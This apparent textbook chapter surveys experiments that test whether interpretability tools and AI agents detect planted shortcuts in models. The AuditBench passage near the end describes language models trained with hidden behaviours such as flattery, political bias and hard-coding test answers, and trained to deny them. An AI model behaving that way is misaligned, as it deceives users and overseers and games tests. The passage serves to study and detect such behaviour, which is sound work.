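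The cheerful tone that earned hearts for Meta's chatbot is spurious if the aim is useful advice and the tone adds nothing to it, but it is part of the target if people are also meant to enjoy the conversation. A textbook on this kind of training, published by Manning, takes the second view, arguing that style is a real source of value, including when it makes a model more fun to use. Saying goodbye to someone who hasn't finished talking is a fault on either view. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because people may enjoy it and rate it highly while it harms them. OpenAI wrote in its first statement about GPT-4o that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, reproduces the statement.

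Arena voters who asked for toxic content really did prefer answers that provided it over refusals, so their votes were not mistakes. Movva and colleagues reversed those labels, putting a judgement about safety above the voters' wishes. Many people would agree with that judgement, but it didn't come from the data. Inspecting the features showed what the voters wanted, but someone still had to decide whether a model should learn that preference.

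Writing in prose instead of lists was the least popular feature in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred it. A single reward model trained on everyone's votes would favour lists even for those annotators. Letting the weight on this feature differ between annotators improved predictions by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations with a person. The researchers recommend limiting such adjustments to low-risk matters like formatting, because a chatbot that adapted to each user's politics could create echo chambers.

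## Experiments with planted shortcuts

Nobody has a complete list of the spurious features in Google Flu Trends or in a model of personality, so people who inspect the features of such models can count the faults they find but not the ones they miss. To count both, researchers plant a spurious feature, often called a shortcut, in the training data, check that a model has learned to use it, and ask people or programs to find it. They can also run the same inspection on a model trained without the shortcut, where any report of it is a false alarm.

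False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose 10 of 100 models use a shortcut, and an inspection method flags 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 that don't. Only 8 of its 35 flags, or 23%, would be correct.

The experiments in this section all used images, text, sound recordings or tables rather than search data, so their detection rates don't carry over directly to a flu model.

### Tags, stripes and blur

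In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The hand X-rays were classified into five stages of child development. To plant a shortcut, the team altered the training images of one class, such as children before puberty, by pasting on a hospital tag, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background.

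To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model spurious if it then switched to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

The team tried three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that most influenced the model's result. Concept tests measure how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as the wrist or a hospital tag, which the inspector chooses and illustrates with sample images. The third kind ranks the training images by their influence on the model's result for a given image.

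They scored the heatmaps by visual similarity. On their scale, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance and anything above 0.75 is a strong one. The "ideal map" in the table marks only the planted signal. The scores are for the simplest of the four heatmap methods.

| Comparison | Hands, tag | Knees, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map and the ideal map, signal present | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
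| Normal model's map and the ideal map, signal present | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | – |
| Spurious and normal models' maps, signal absent | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

When a model relied on the tag, its heatmaps marked the tag. But a normal model's heatmaps marked it almost as clearly, and for the dogs slightly more clearly, so an inspector could not have told from the heatmaps which model used the tag. Another method, Guided Backprop, came closer to the ideal map for the hands (0.81), but so did its maps for the normal model (0.61). The blur barely showed up in the maps.

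The last row is for an inspector who doesn't know about the signal and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would give this inspector no clear warning. The resemblance was weak on their own scale, so the two models' maps did differ, but an inspector usually has only one model and can't make that comparison.

Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, and gave no false alarms on normal models. They missed the blur even when someone tested for it. When the team tested only for parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for the spurious and normal models looked alike. Ranking the training images worked only if the inspector started from an image that contained the signal. The team also tried a program that cuts images into segments and proposes each as a concept, but it isolated the tag in only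 25% of the examples.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown.

### Inspectors without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

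| Explanation shown | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, spurious model | Warned, normal model | Warned, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept tests led people to clearly reject the spurious model, and only when people had been warned. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept tests lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating as much as the spurious model's, so they seem to have made people more suspicious in general.

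Planted shortcuts can mislead even people who know the subject. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%. Advice from a reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The researchers had also trained some models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help, even though they marked features outside the lungs, such as bone density.

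These clinicians knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, but the experiment only measured whether they would notice the model's fault while diagnosing a patient. Someone asked to audit the model might have done better.

People have to work out what a marked area of a heatmap means, but a list of named features avoids that difficulty. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants could see the weights. In the first experiment, the last two of twelve test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. The researchers had chosen apartments that an ordinary model mispriced, rather than planting a fault in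 the model.

Over four experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing a two-feature model's weights helped people predict what the model would do. But people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the model's wrong prices for unusual apartments than people who saw only its estimates, probably because of information overload. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out that the apartments were unusual. Participants who could see the weights also corrected the errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model.

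In another group of experiments, inspectors were given a list of possible faults. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted triggers, such as a small patch, a visual style or an everyday object, in an image classifier. One trigger, a smiley emoji, made the classifier label almost any picture containing it as a bullfrog. Tools then produced pictures meant to reveal each trigger. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), crowdworkers picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time.

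Guessing would give 12.5%. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share who did recognise it, k, satisfies

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k = 0.42. People inspecting a real model don't have a list of options that includes the answer, so they would probably do worse.

### Professors and nurses

The best-known success comes from text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. Testing on held-out biographies with the same pattern could not have revealed whether the classifier relied on gender.

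The classifier was built on a small language model. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to describe its internal numbers as features, and found 67 that contributed to its accuracy. They read the texts on which each feature was most active and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, many because they responded to gendered language, and set all 55 to zero.

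They then tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On this set, a classifier that ignored gender would match a person's gender 50% of the time. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
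| Concept bottleneck, an earlier method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing 55 features chosen by hand raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%, as much as removing features chosen using gender labels. After retraining on the original, one-sided data, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. So without those 55 features, the language model still held enough information to tell the two professions apart.

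The task was unusually well suited to inspection. There were only 67 features to read, and recognising that a feature for the word "she" is irrelevant to someone's profession takes no special training. The features were also understandable. The researchers tried to judge individual neurons the same way but gave up because almost none of them made sense.

The judges had another advantage, since they had built the dataset and knew that gender was the unwanted signal. Marks and colleagues say the method doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, because a judge only has to ask whether a feature is relevant to profession. That is plausible for gender, but a test with judges who hadn't seen the data would show how far the claim holds, particularly for a shortcut that sounds relevant, as "bronchitis" does for flu.

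Later work has reused the test. *SAEBench* (2025) replaces the human judge with a program that removes the features that contribute most to predicting gender. This avoids the need to inspect features by hand, but someone has to identify gender as the problem and supply labels for it. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a newer way to find the features, with accuracy similar to the original method's and sometimes slightly better.

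### Faults in existing datasets

Finding a fault by reading features doesn't prove that the features were necessary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 text datasets. They came across existing faults rather than planting any, then checked whether simpler methods could find them too.

One dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. The researchers then trained an ordinary logistic regression on the language model's activations and ran it over 2.8 million tokens from other texts, where it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

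Another dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences, but it often conflicted with the labels. The researchers read the sentences where the two conflicted and found that most were in fact ungrammatical. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression flagged many of the same sentences, but the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones.

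So simpler methods could have found both faults. However, Kantamneni and colleagues already knew where to look from inspecting the features when they tried those methods, and someone starting with the logistic regression might not have thought to check the punctuation.

Language models wrote the features' names, and some were wrong. One feature identified places in Italy almost perfectly but was named "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an inspector would probably have removed it.

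A feature's name can be correct and still mislead. In a task about whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", a language model ranked a feature named "mentions of living rooms" as the most relevant of eight. The feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded only to the English words. As with "flu contagious", the name gave no reason to reject the feature. In some tasks, removing less relevant features improved results on translated or otherwise altered text, but by much less than the alterations had reduced them.

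### AI agents as inspectors

AI agents can read far more features than a person can, and recent experiments measure how often they find shortcuts that researchers have planted. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) altered public tables about subjects such as housing, traffic and bicycle rentals. The columns had ordinary names, and six AI models could analyse the tables by writing code.

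The models correctly answered 83.8% of the questions about faulty data, such as which column marked corrupted rows, but only 41.9% of the questions about how features affected the target. The latter included finding a feature the researchers had shuffled so that it no longer predicted anything, and two features that mattered only in combination. Results ranged from 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

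The researchers then gave the models ready-made summaries, including a curve of each feature's estimated effect. Accuracy on the second kind of question rose to 68.0%, while accuracy on faulty data barely changed. Without the summaries, the models answered 51.0% of questions correctly when they used statistical terms and 32.8% when they described the same problem in business language. The summaries raised these figures to 70.8% and 65.1%, narrowing the gap.

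One error resembles the chance matches in search data. When asked for the strongest combination of two columns in a traffic table, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the month and the weather description, but the right answer was the month and the temperature. Twelve months and 28 descriptions make 336 combinations, which leaves about three of the table's 1,000 rows for each, so large differences between combinations can easily arise by chance. When given the summaries, the same model found the right pair.

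Most of these questions told the model what kind of pattern to look for. Jiang, Sun and colleagues gave less guidance in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They added 10 texts to 990 others, with planted correlations such as Croatian text full of emojis and discussions of baseball rules written in slang. They recovered the planted pairs by looking for named features that often occurred together although their names had little in common. A language model that read the texts and listed unexpected correlations found the planted ones only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

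About 61,500 named features form 1.9 billion possible pairs, too many for anyone to read. Filtering shortens the list, but a person still has to decide which of the remaining pairs matter. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that the planted pairs survived the filter. Because the researchers already knew which pairs they had planted, it doesn't show whether someone without that knowledge would have picked them out.

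Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested inspectors who were not told what the fault was in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. These behaviours are habits rather than spurious correlations, but detecting them is a similar problem. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

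The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best added tool, which had the model continue many different unfinished texts, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help in some cases. For one set of models biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

In another case, the model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use this evidence and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better.

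Neither benchmark is a good test of false alarms. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, and the agent faced no penalty for wrong guesses. False alarms did cause harm with one tool, which altered the models' internal numbers to make their answers more honest. The answers often described faults the models didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

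*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports on both missed shortcuts and false alarms. Classifiers trained on sound recordings with five planted correlations learned four of them as shortcuts. An automatic method clearly identified three. It also detected the fourth, the sound of wind, but described it only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without a shortcut. The result is encouraging, but four shortcuts are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

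### Testing a suspected cue

Once an inspector suspects a feature, a statistical test can help separate real shortcuts from false alarms. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, uses the exceptions in the training data. Suppose exclamation marks usually accompany positive film reviews. The test takes the negative reviews that contain exclamation marks, measures how often the classifier wrongly calls them positive, and compares that rate with the rate for reviews without them.

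If the classifier made this mistake for 60 of 200 negative reviews with exclamation marks and 100 of 1,000 without, the rates would be 30% and 10%. The difference in standard errors is

z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √(0.133 × 0.867 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)) = 7.6

where 0.133 is the overall rate, 160 out of 1,200. Such a large difference would almost never arise by chance. It could still arise if reviews with exclamation marks were harder to classify for some other reason, so the method uses this test only as a first screen. For features that pass, it goes on to generate altered versions of the texts.

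The test works only if the data contain exceptions to the correlation. The biographies included only male professors and female nurses, so no count could have separated gender from profession. Before 2009, the flu models' data included almost no weeks when flu was high but winter searches were low.
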